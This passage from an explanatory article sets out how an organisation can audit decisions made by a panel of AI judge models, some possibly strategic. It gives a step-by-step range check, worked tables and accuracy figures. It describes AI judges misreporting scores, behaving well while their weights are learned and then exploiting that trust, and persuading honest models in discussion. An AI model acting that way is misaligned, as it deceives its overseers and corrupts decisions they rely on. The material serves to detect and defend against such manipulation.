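An adversary that knows about negative weights can exploit them. If both adversaries in this example start voting for the right answer, the panel chooses the wrong one every time. If their weights were zero, the honest model would decide alone and be right about 60% of the time. Zero is therefore a safer minimum unless the organisation knows why a seat is wrong and expects the cause to persist, as with software that swaps yes and no.

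Stan and Napoletano acknowledge that the defence works only if the adversary misbehaves while the panel is learning the weights, keeps misbehaving afterwards and stays in the same seat. A model that behaves well during learning and misbehaves later keeps the panel's trust, much like an expert who builds a reputation to exploit it later.

Discussion also weakened the defence, because the adversaries persuaded honest models to change their answers. With two adversaries and one learned weight per seat, accuracy was 93.3% using only the opening answers and 73.6% using the full discussion.

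### A procedure for checking the panel's decisions

An organisation can apply the following procedure without knowing which model, if any, is strategic.

1. Reject scores outside the scale, and ask again when a reply is unreadable. Don't record a missing score as zero.
2. Count the seats by model family, and treat each family as one possible expert.
3. Choose the aggregation rule before any scores arrive.
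4. For each item, calculate the lowest and highest results that each seat could produce, with the other scores held fixed. Do the same for each family with more than one seat.
5. If the pass mark falls within any of these ranges, send the item to a further check.
6. Remove each family in turn, recalculate the results and note which decisions change.

In this example, family A has two of the five seats, and families B, C and D have one each. The panel passes anything with a median score of at least 60. "Range for one seat" runs from the lowest to the highest median that any single seat could produce.

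| Item | A1 | A2 | B | C | D | Median | Range for one seat | Range for family A | Median without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 74 | 70 | 78 | 66 | 72 | 70–74 | 66–78 | 70 |
| 2 | 64 | 66 | 40 | 62 | 50 | 62 | 50–64 | 40–62 | 50 |
| 3 | 75 | 76 | 45 | 70 | 72 | 72 | 70–75 | 45–72 | 70 |
| 4 | 63 | 65 | 64 | 62 | 61 | 63 | 62–64 | 61–64 | 62 |

Item 2 needs a further check because one seat could change its pass to a fail. No single seat could change the result for item 3, but family A could make the item fail by lowering both of the family's scores. Removing family A wouldn't have revealed this, since the median without it is still a pass. The procedure therefore calculates each family's range as well as the result without that family.

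Item 4 passes comfortably, although its median is close to the pass mark, because all five judges scored it above 60. Suppose the software couldn't read B's first reply and got the score of 64 from a second request. If the software had recorded a zero instead, the median would have been 62 and the item would still have passed. The mean would have fallen from 63 to 50.2, and the item would have failed if judged by its mean.

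The rule also determines how many items need checking. Under the mean, one seat could have changed the decision on all four items. For example, item 1's mean would have been 56.4 instead of 72 if C had reported 0 instead of 78. Under the median with five seats, no single seat can change the decision if at least four scores are on the same side of the pass mark.

In the last step, suppose the panel takes the lower of the two middle scores when an even number of scores remain. Removing A or C then turns item 2 into a fail, while removing B or D changes nothing. One changed decision isn't evidence of manipulation, but the organisation should run the favouritism test if removing a family changes many decisions and most of those changes hurt that family's own products.

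### What the check can catch

Step 5 catches every decision that one seat has reversed by misreporting. The honest and strategic results both lie within that seat's range, so if they are on opposite sides of the pass mark, the pass mark is within the range too. The organisation doesn't need to know which seat lied or what its honest score would have been. The same applies to a family if the organisation has grouped the seats correctly.

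A dishonest judge can still keep some wrong decisions from being checked. Suppose the other four judges vote 3–1 for the wrong answer. An honest fifth judge who sees the right answer would make the vote 3–2, which sends the item to a further check, while a dishonest one would make it 4–1 and the wrong decision would stand.

The next table shows the combined effect on the panel of five whose members are each right 70% of the time. It counts each seat as a separate expert and assumes that the further check always finds the right answer.

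| Panel | Items checked | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, all honest | 44.1% | 83.7% | 96.9% |
| Independent, one always wrong | 67.6% | 65.2% | 91.6% |
| Shared draw 40% of the time, all honest | 26.5% | 78.2% | 86.2% |
| Shared draw 40% of the time, one always wrong | 40.6% | 67.1% | 83.0% |

On the independent panel, the check reduces the loss caused by one saboteur from 18.5 points to 5.3. It is much less effective against shared errors. When the judges share a draw 40% of the time, an honest panel sends fewer items for checking, but the share of all items that are decided wrongly and left unchecked rises from 3.1% to 13.8%.

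The further check should therefore come from outside the panel's pool of models, such as from a person or, for computer code, a test run. Another model may provide little new evidence. In Kohli's experiment, going from five judges to nine added only about 0.2 effective votes, and removing any one of six judges made the panel more accurate.

The organisation should also check a random sample of the decisions on which all the judges agreed. If 9% of them are wrong, as in Kohli's main test, a sample of 50 has a 99% chance of containing at least one error.
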